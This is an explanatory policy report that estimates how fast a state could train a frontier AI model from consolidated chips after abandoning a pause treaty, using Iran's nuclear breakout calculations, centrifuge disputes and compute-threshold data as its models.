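# Breakout time from a consolidated AI chip stock to a frontier training run

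## What breakout time means for AI chips

Arms-control analysts first used the term "breakout time" for nuclear weapons, where it usually meant the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In AI governance, it means the time a state or company would need to finish a large training run after abandoning an agreement that forbids such runs, starting from the chips it already holds.

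Suppose a group of governments agrees to stop training more capable AI models, and each moves its AI chips into a few sites where foreign inspectors work. One government then tells the inspectors to leave a site with 100,000 chips and starts training a new model there. The others want to know how long the run will take and whether they can stop it before it ends. No government has agreed to such a pause and no such site exists, so every figure for breakout time depends on assumptions about the chips, the site and the model.

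### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Analysts usually measure a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, by comparing the chips' computing speeds with that of Nvidia's H100. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, where one FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. This report uses the definition of an H100-equivalent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. The treaty sets it at 990 trillion FLOP per second, so 100,000 H100s have a combined rated speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

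A trained model consists of weights, hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine how the model answers. During training, the chips process a vast body of text and other data, measure the model's errors and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this until the errors stop falling or the budget runs out. The size of the run is the total FLOP used. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model or train it further, so a state that already has a strong model needs less computing for the next one than a state that starts from nothing.

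Frontier training runs are too large for a handful of chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the earliest being OpenAI's GPT-4. One H100 at its full rated speed would need some 320 years for a run of that size, while 100,000 of them would need 28 hours. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach half their rated speed when estimating the cost of training runs. At that speed, the run on 100,000 chips would take a little over two days, and a run a hundred times larger would take nearly eight months. These are theoretical estimates for a site that already works as one machine, and they exclude everything the state has to do before the run can start.

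The chips also have to work together. In training, each chip handles a slice of the data or the model, and the chips must combine their results at every step before the next can begin. Slow links between them leave chips idle. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, requires much less communication, because a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests without exchanging anything with other groups. Engineers therefore distinguish a stock of chips from a cluster, which is a set of chips with the housing, power and high-speed links, or interconnect, needed to train one model together. A site that serves customers with 100,000 chips may still lack some of what it needs to train one model on all of them.

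### The pause that the estimate assumes

The draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 is the most detailed description of this kind of pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts some AI research, while people keep using existing models. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely.

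The treaty mainly controls hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate the existing chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data and whistleblowers. Governments would then consolidate them under Article V, which would require any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s to move into a monitored facility. The facilities would have to be accessible and few enough for inspectors to watch. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster.

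Scher and colleagues define a set of chips broadly, to stop owners from splitting a large cluster on paper. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they share a workload over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building already exceed the limit on a set. That limit is low because larger sets can reach the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit much faster. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach it, and the 100,000 chips in the opening case would take less than three hours.

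Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. A training run above a lower threshold would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Article VII would also let the treaty's technical body cap the interconnect, so that chips could serve users well but would train a large model badly, and would require a facility to close if inspectors could not verify its chips. Other articles put chip factories and the sale and transfer of chips under supervision.

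Consolidation makes breakout easier to detect, because the chips are easy to count and any change in their use is easier to notice than it would be across thousands of scattered server rooms. But it also puts a very large number of chips, along with much of the power and cooling they need, inside the borders and under the control of a single state. Inspectors can observe and report what happens there, but they cannot stop its government from taking over the building.

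Scher and colleagues use the term "breakout time" when they acknowledge this difficulty. A country might flout the agreement and try to build superintelligence, and existing AI chips might make its breakout time too short for others to stop it. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the industry that makes them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft gives no figure for the case in which the chips survive, although its own terms would allow them to. Scher and colleagues rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

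They measure breakout time to superintelligence, but they concede when discussing the treaty's limits that nobody can say how much computing that takes. A more tractable definition measures the time to the end of a frontier training run, meaning a run of about the size that developers use for the most capable models at the date in question. An analyst can calculate this by dividing the size of the run in FLOP by the speed of the chips. The end of the run is also a natural deadline for everyone else to act, because the state can then copy the finished weights and move them out of the site, and closing or destroying the site no longer undoes the breach.

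Measuring breakout time to a frontier training run is simpler, but that run may not produce a dangerous model, or a smaller run may be enough to produce one. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, and they would restrict research largely for this reason.

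A lawful exit from the treaty would differ greatly from the opening case. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, and during that year the withdrawing state would have to cooperate with steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) bases its discussion of a suitable notice period on how long a state would take to build a frontier data centre. The fastest build to date took about four months, and a notice period of that length would fall in the lower third of those in an earlier survey of 86 international agreements. Construction time is a suitable benchmark for a state that still has to build its facilities, but a state that hosts a large consolidated site has already built much of what it needs.

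The number of AI chips could keep growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies how compute growth affects such agreements, including the verified US–China pause in the AI 2040 scenario. In its model, the time the trailing side would need to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. The gap in ability between the two sides is unchanged, but the trailing side has more computing power by then. A breakout estimate therefore needs a date, and one from the year of signing would become outdated unless the parties also stopped the stock from growing.

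### Three clocks

Whether a breakout time of four months gives other governments enough time to respond depends on what they know and how fast they can act. Three intervals matter, and they are easily confused.

Breakout time starts with the first forbidden step and ends when the training run ends. Detection delay starts at the same moment and ends when other parties conclude that a breakout is under way. Response time is what those parties then need to decide on an effective answer and carry it out. Two subtractions connect them:

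warning time = breakout time − detection delay

margin = warning time − response time

A negative margin means that the response takes effect only after the run has finished. Suppose, with invented figures, that the state in the opening case needs 150 days from its first forbidden step to the end of the run, the other governments need 10 days to agree on what is happening, and an effective response takes them 90 days. The warning time is 140 days and the margin is 50. Now suppose the state spends the first 70 of its 150 days rewiring the site under a pretext before it expels the inspectors. The breakout time is unchanged, but if the other governments again need 10 days after the expulsion to agree, the detection delay is 80 days, the warning time falls to 70 and the margin is minus 20.

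This is why the clock starts with the first forbidden step, even when the expulsion makes the news. In an overt breakout, a state openly departs from the agreement using declared chips. In covert diversion, a state appears to comply but secretly uses declared or undeclared chips for forbidden training. Many plausible cases would combine the two, with secret preparation followed by an overt breakout.

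A state that expels inspectors could still delay the response. The MIRI draft gives it five days to answer an inquiry, which it could spend describing the expulsion as a dispute over one inspector or a security scare. The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If one of them broke out, the other could not expect much from the Council and would have to rely on its own intelligence and measures. Article XII allows measures ranging from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyber or military action against the facility, and they differ enormously in how soon they would stop a training run, if they stopped it at all. A company that breaks out against its government's wishes is much easier to deal with, since the government can send in the police or cut the power.

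### Where matters stand in late 2026

The idea of slowing AI development has entered ordinary politics in 2026, mostly under the name "pacing". In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found the term vague enough to cover many different policies. Work on verification is still at an early stage, judging by IFP's recommendations that a consortium build a fully verifiable data centre and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing.

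Company leaders have moved partly in the same direction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and published a sequel on 30 November. He now wants the US government to have the power to halt development of a model temporarily, and he said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI, but the Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of six technology companies signed in September.

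Washington and Beijing agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they would have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. They announced no major breakthrough, and new American controls on chip exports had come into dispute only days before (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a "Manchester compact" on AI at a G20 summit in November 2027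 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

None of this amounts to a pause or would consolidate any chips. The closest thing to a first step is a proposal in Congress, which Amodei supports, to track more closely the Nvidia chips that American companies sell abroad. Its purpose is export control, but any consolidation would also have to begin with a register of where chips are.

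Analysts have to estimate the margin from several parts, some of which they know better than others. The method, along with some warnings about it, comes from Iran's nuclear programme. The next step is to choose which training run counts as the finish line, since its size can change the answer from days to most of a year. Breakout time starts when the inspectors are expelled and is the sum of the time needed to convert the chips into a working cluster, assemble the software, weights and staff, and complete the run. Detection delay and response time then determine whether the warning is long enough. Custody of the chips comes last because whether governments keep, disable or dismantle them changes nearly every earlier figure.

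## How the nuclear estimate was made and where it misled

Analysts estimated Iran's nuclear breakout time by dividing the enrichment work required by the rate at which its gas centrifuges could do it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, above the 0.7 per cent found in natural uranium. The centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, and each pass raises the share a little. Power reactors typically run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 per cent.

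### Dividing the work by the machines

Nuclear breakout estimates take their endpoint from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, and it bases its inspection goals on that amount. For highly enriched uranium, the amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent. Many writers mistakenly call this the minimum for a bomb, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* points out.

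Analysts count the work in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of sorting uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part, the "tails". The number needed depends on how enriched the starting material is and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, took his figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. With tails of 0.4 per cent, making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes 170 SWU, so 28 kilograms take nearly 4,800. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

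Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU of work a year. The estimate is then a single division:

breakout time in years = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s before the 2015 nuclear deal. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, or nearly seven months. For the 5,060 machines the deal allowed, the result is 0.99 years, or nearly twelve months.

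The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks Iran's programme, estimated 6.8 months and one year in 2015, almost the same as Heinonen. It assumed 4,000 SWU per bomb, because it expected Iran to need only 16 kilograms in the finished core, and an average output of 0.79 SWU per machine. Both numbers are about a fifth lower than Heinonen's, so the differences cancel. With Heinonen's 5,000 SWU and the lower output, 5,060 machines need 15 months. With 4,000 SWU and Heinonen's higher output, they need nine and a half. Another Washington Institute analysis used an output of about 1.3 SWU, implied by a remark from Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and concluded that breakout might take seven or eight months instead of a year.

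A stock of partly enriched uranium changes the result much more than these disagreements do. Most of the work goes into the early stages, when the operator has to get rid of the largest mass of unwanted isotope. Henderson's figures per kilogram give the following times for one significant quantity, at 1 SWU per machine:

| Starting material | Work needed | 9,000 machines | 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
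| Natural uranium (0.7%) | about 4,800 SWU | 6.4 months | 11.3 months |
| Reactor-grade (3.67%) | about 1,800 SWU | 2.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Research-reactor grade (19.75%) | about 500 SWU | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |

The shorter times assume that the state starts with enough of the material, which for reactor-grade uranium means about a tonne. A state in a hurry can also leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which uses up its stock faster but needs less enrichment work. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, another American think tank, called a stock of enriched uranium "stored enrichment work", a phrase it borrowed from two physicists.

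### From two or three months to a year

When Iran, the United States and five other powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges in its two enrichment plants, about 9,900 of them enriching uranium, and 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in gas form. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, Iran could have produced one significant quantity in two to three months by using every installed centrifuge and its whole stock.

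Under the deal, Iran kept 6,104 installed IR-1s for ten years but could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It also had to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and stay under that limit for 15 years. The stock limit mattered as much as the centrifuge limit. The Wisconsin Project calculated that 5,060 machines with an ample stock could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in 2.9 months, so removing centrifuges alone would have gained very little time. With 300 kilograms, less than a third of what one bomb requires, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

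*Coming Up Short*, a more recent blog post, uses a deliberately simple model to show how the parts add up to a year. Iran begins with 5,000 SWU of yearly capacity and 300 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium, and each month it installs two more cascades, which are linked groups of about 170 centrifuges. After seven months it has the necessary tonne of low-enriched uranium. Enriching that to 90 per cent takes just under two more months. The remaining time goes into reconnecting the cascades for the higher enrichment level, a stage that involves, in the post's words, "some hand-waving". The one-year figure therefore depended on an assumption about how fast Iranian engineers could install centrifuges, and the main public dispute over the deal was about that assumption.

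### The dispute over 14,000 stored centrifuges

The nuclear deal did not require Iran to destroy its surplus centrifuges. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas at Austin criticized this in *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw* (2015), published in *The New York Times* three weeks before the deal was final. He counted roughly 14,000 machines that Iran would keep, mainly as spare parts, and called it "laughable" to assume that a state racing for a bomb would leave them in storage. He estimated that once engineers had connected them and brought them up to speed, Iran's capacity could be more than three times the official assumption, and that breakout would take about three months.

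In a reply published by Brookings, *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a writer who had worked on the US fact sheet for the 2013 interim agreement conceded that Iran would use the stored machines. But engineers have to install, balance and spin up each centrifuge, and careless work destroys them. Iran added just over 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year. Its fastest pace between two IAEA counts in the Wisconsin Project's record was about 2,250 machines in 101 days. At that pace, installing 14,000 would take nearly 21 months.

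Critics doubted that Iran's peacetime pace of installing centrifuges showed how fast it could work in a crash programme. Salehi had warned that Iran could put all its dismantled centrifuges back into operation within 45 days, and a Belfer Center policy brief from Harvard found the claim plausible because Iran had already made and installed more than 20,000. That would mean installing about 300 machines a day, compared with about 16 a day in Iran's best year. American officials had also considered disabling the stored equipment so that reconnecting it would take longer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute objected that only North Korea had ever tried such measures, and that it had undone many of them faster than expected. The think tank also cited analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, who could not devise even a hypothetical method that would take more than six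 months to reverse.

The division at the start of this section shows how much the breakout time depends on how fast stored machines are installed. The table starts from 5,060 IR-1s and natural uranium, adds stored machines each month, and stops when the total work reaches 5,000 SWU. It ignores breakages and cascade reconfiguration.

| How fast Iran installs the stored machines | Breakout time |
|---|---|
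| It installs none | 11.9 months |
| 500 a month, as in 2012–13 | 8.4 months |
| 1,000 a month | 7.0 months |
| All 14,000 within 45 days, as Salehi claimed | 3.7 months |
| All 14,000 at once | 3.1 months |

Kuperman's three-month estimate corresponds to the last row, which no engineer could achieve. The first row is just as unrealistic, since it assumes Iran would leave a warehouse full of usable machines idle. At the pace Iran had managed, the stored machines would have shortened the estimate by about three and a half months. That fits the view in *Uranium* that critics could plausibly cut "a few months or more" from the official one-year estimate.

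The Brookings article also made two arguments for storage that did not depend on the arithmetic. The first was that inspectors would notice thousands of machines leaving storage, so the installation period would serve as a warning. The second was that an Iran without spare centrifuges would demand the right to make new ones, and that a legal centrifuge industry would help hide a secret one. Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* awarded Kuperman's article a mock prize for clouding the debate. Kuperman (2015) replied in July, in *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, that after three months the world could no longer rule out an Iranian bomb, whether or not Iran had made one. David Albright, who led the Institute for Science and International Security, took a middle position. The Tower reported that he thought Iran should ideally destroy the surplus, because reinstalling it would bring back breakout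 times far shorter than a year. In the end, Iran stored the machines at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under IAEA monitoring.

AI chips that a state unplugs and stores under a pause would raise the same dispute as Iran's idle centrifuges. One side would count every chip in the warehouse, and the other would count only those in working racks. Which count was closer to right would depend on how many chips technicians could connect each day. Unlike centrifuges, chips need no balancing and do not shatter if installed in a hurry, so the slow pace that Iran's defenders relied on is a poor guide to how fast a state could reconnect stored chips.

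### What the estimate left out

The estimate covers only the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, Arms Control Association, 2020) lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into powder and then into a metal core, assembling the other components, and fitting the weapon to a missile. Former American officials thought these steps might take about a year. According to a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the uranium but about two years to build a bomb. Politicians who quoted breakout time as the time to a weapon therefore made the danger look more immediate than it was.

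There is still a good reason to stop the estimate at the uranium. Making it takes the most resources and happens in large plants that inspectors know. The later steps need much less space and are easier to hide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. They may also overlap with making the uranium. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year for the uranium and a year for the rest but could do both at once, for a total of about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

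Both defenders and critics of the deal also objected to counting only one bomb. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which opposed the deal, observed that a state with material for a single weapon would have nothing left after testing it, and would have no deterrent if it skipped the test, so the institute concluded that the promised year was almost meaningless. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, also considered a one-bomb breakout highly improbable, but concluded that the short pre-deal estimates had exaggerated the threat. Both conclusions can be right, because a target of several bombs lengthens every estimate, including the pre-deal ones.

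Breakout estimates are often called worst cases, but they are so only in some respects. Henderson warned that his figures assumed perfect performance, which was unlikely even without the sabotage that Iran's plants had suffered. Iran had also never produced weapons-grade uranium and could expect technical trouble. A true worst case would also assume a smaller bomb. The Wisconsin Project cited experts who thought that a moderately skilled team could manage with as little as seven kilograms of weapons-grade uranium if it accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Brookings article replied that a state risking war for its first weapon would want to be sure that it worked. That is a reasonable judgement about Iranian caution, but a reader who sees only "one year" cannot tell which inputs the analyst chose pessimistically.

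The one-year estimate covered only declared sites, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Heinonen described a mixed route in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium openly and then move it to a small hidden plant for the final stage. Supporters of the deal relied on inspectors' access to undeclared sites to address this risk, and did not claim that centrifuge limits would prevent it. A State Department official defended the estimate more modestly, as a useful way to quantify negotiating goals.

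Location could matter even at a declared site. Fordow, Iran's smaller enrichment plant, lies deep under a mountain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued that Iran would choose it for a breakout because it might survive air strikes, and that a slow run there could be safer for Iran than a fast one at Natanz. The period that mattered was before the machines were underground, when outsiders could still interfere. A breakout time is of little use unless the analyst also knows whether anyone can reach the site.

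The capacity to build a bomb also doesn't show whether a government wants one. By June 2020 Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but Davenport and Masterson saw no sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Iran had announced its violations to the IAEA in advance and said it would reverse them if the other parties kept their side of the deal. Davenport and Masterson thought Tehran was using the shorter breakout time as a bargaining tool.

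### After the United States left the deal

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and stopped its extra monitoring in February 2021. A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran might need as little as one week to make the uranium for a weapon, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week". The estimate had fallen from a year to a week without the dash for a bomb that it was supposed to measure. Iran had instead taken a series of open steps, none of which on its own led to the kind of response that a year's warning was meant to allow.

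In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to produce a finished weapon, a longer measure than breakout time. Afterwards it raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. That estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after a new war had begun on 28 February, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, potentially enough for ten bombs, and the IAEA cannot say where it is now. On 16 November 2026 Iran announced that it would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently, according to Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, which found no verified evidence of a move towards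 a weapon. Three days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026)). Analysts can still calculate a breakout time, but they have to guess the number of centrifuges and the stock of uranium, figures that inspectors used to supply.

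A new agreement could not easily restore the old margin. *Coming Up Short* estimates that Iran was installing about six cascades a month in 2025, three times the rate in its model of the 2015 deal, and that each new machine did about 6 SWU a year instead of 1. With those values, the 2015 limits would now give a breakout time of only four to five months. Even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, breakout would take only six or seven months, provided it had machines or parts in reserve. The author does not know whether it does, after years without monitoring and repeated damage to its factories. But limits on equipment cannot remove what Iranian engineers have learned.

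### Iraq in 1990 and North Korea in 2002–03

States have twice turned on nuclear material that inspectors were already watching, and the two cases went very differently.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within weeks its government ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. The IAEA checked this fuel about twice a year. Engineers planned to extract the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further and finish a weapon in the first half of 1991. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and found the fuel in place, because the engineers had not yet begun to process it. The American-led air campaign that started on 17 January 1991 damaged the nuclear site and ended the attempt. Other governments did not know about the breakout until August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes,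 fled to Jordan.

North Korea ended its nuclear freeze almost entirely in the open. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and left about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium under IAEA seals and cameras. After a dispute with Washington over a suspected secret enrichment programme, it announced on 12 December 2002 that it would restart the reactor. It began breaking the seals and disabling the cameras on 21 December, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave. They were gone by the end of the year. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

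The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February. The Council met in April, expressed concern and imposed no penalty, while the United States was occupied with its invasion of Iraq. Six-nation talks began in August. In October North Korea said that it had finished extracting the plutonium, enough for several bombs, and it tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The UN imposed sanctions aimed at its nuclear programme only after the test. Other governments had known of the breakout from the first day and had months to act, so a longer breakout time would have helped them only if they had been willing to use it.

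### From uranium to chips

The same division works for AI chips, with FLOP in place of SWU and chips in place of centrifuges. The weights of an existing model give a head start, as partly enriched uranium does. The unreliable inputs are likely to be similar too, namely how fast technicians can connect stored machines and how many machines were never declared.

Missing 1 per cent of the machines would have been harmless with Iran's first-generation centrifuges but would not be with AI chips, because so many chips exist and each does so much. Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges at its two plants in 2015. Had inspectors missed 1 per cent of that number, Iran would have had 195 secret IR-1s, which would need more than 25 years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Suppose governments consolidate a million H100s and miss another 10,000, also about 1 per cent. Connected as one cluster and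 running at half their rated speed, those chips would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Frontier runs are larger and would take longer.

The case for keeping AI chips in use is also much stronger than it was for Iran's centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project noted that Iran had no civilian need in 2015 for its own enriched uranium, because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor. Iran therefore lost little by idling centrifuges, apart from pride and bargaining power. Businesses and governments depend on AI chips daily, so a pause agreement that lets people keep using existing models would leave many chips powered and connected, more like Iran's running centrifuges than its stored ones.

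Each atomic bomb needs its own uranium, which was the basis of the argument that no sensible state would break out for just one weapon. A state that finishes one training run, however, can copy the weights as often as it likes and immediately use the chips to run the copies or train a successor. Centrifuges can also be reused, but the uranium they produce can't be copied. The first completed run could therefore be worth a breakout, while the first 25 kilograms of uranium-235 probably was not.

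Existing AI models can write code and help run experiments for the next model, while enriched uranium does not help anyone design a better centrifuge. A state that had broken out could use some of its chips for this research while it prepared the others for training, and so reduce the number of FLOP it needed. Iran's centrifuges became about six times as productive in the decade after the deal. At the historical trend cited in the MIRI draft treaty, algorithms would improve by the same factor in about 20 months, even without help from existing models.

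## Decide what counts as a completed breakout

Estimates of Iran's breakout time used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the endpoint because the IAEA had already chosen that amount for its inspections. No agency has chosen an equivalent for AI. The four candidates are a training run above a legal limit, a run that matches the most capable models at the time of the pause, a model with a particular dangerous ability, and superintelligence. This choice can change the estimated breakout time more than almost any other input. The same 100,000 chips would need about seven hours to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and nearly five months to repeat the largest run on public record.

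### Four possible finish lines

Legal limits are the easiest to work with, because negotiators write them in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, cap further training of models that predate the agreement at 10²³, and require the inspectors' approval for any run above 10²². The limit for new models is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or so used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues do not expect models below that limit to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want to leave some room for algorithms to improve. They set a lower limit for older models because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. Many of those have public weights, so an agreement cannot stop people from using them, though it might stop people from changing them much.

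*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also builds its proposed pause around a FLOP limit, and gives 10²⁵ as a ceiling often cited in regulatory proposals. The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, thresholds like these identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. They do not mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

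Passing a legal limit shows that a state has broken the agreement, but the limit is a poor deadline for stopping it. A state with a large site would pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the first day of training, before anyone could respond, and a model trained with that much compute might be no better than ones anybody can download.

Matching the frontier is a more useful test of a completed breakout for a state that starts behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a similar test when it estimates how long the trailing side would need to catch up with a frozen frontier. The leading state could keep using its best model during the pause and would gain little from a second one of equal ability, so it would have to train something better. How much better is a guess, but the pace before the pause offers a benchmark. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates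 that training runs for frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a leading state that wanted to be one year ahead of the frozen frontier would need a run roughly five times the size of the last one.

Under their own safety policies, AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if a model has one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training on this basis too, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. They would use broad performance tests only to adjust the FLOP limit, lowering it when a new model matches an older one with less computation. Analysts can get a partial answer if an existing model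 already has the ability, since repeating its training run should be enough to produce the ability again. For an ability that no model has yet, they have no FLOP total from which to calculate a breakout time.

Scher and colleagues count a breakout as complete when it produces superintelligence, which has no known FLOP total either. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no test could safely confirm that ability. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. This works as a legal rule, and it shows why an analyst ends up using a FLOP total. Only the legal limit and the frontier run provide one directly.

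### The size of frontier runs

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The better estimates use the number of chips and the length of the run, or the size of the model and its training data. When a developer discloses none of these, Epoch AI infers the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. On models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on the compute they use to work through a problem at length before answering.

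xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, has the largest training run with a reasonably documented compute total. Epoch AI put that total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) quoted this figure when it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A year after its estimate, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

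Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the biggest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and he names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the most likely example. He bases this on the size of model that the latest chips can run at an acceptable speed and on the computing that companies can spare for training. No developer has confirmed the figure, but it is plausible, since fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have given about twice as much, 2.5 × 10²⁷, by the middle of 2026. Nesov expects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028, so a breakout from a pause that began then would need much more computation, though the world would also have more chips.

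| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Chips and length of the run |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with similar models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3's resources, scaled up |
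| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's inference from chips and model size |

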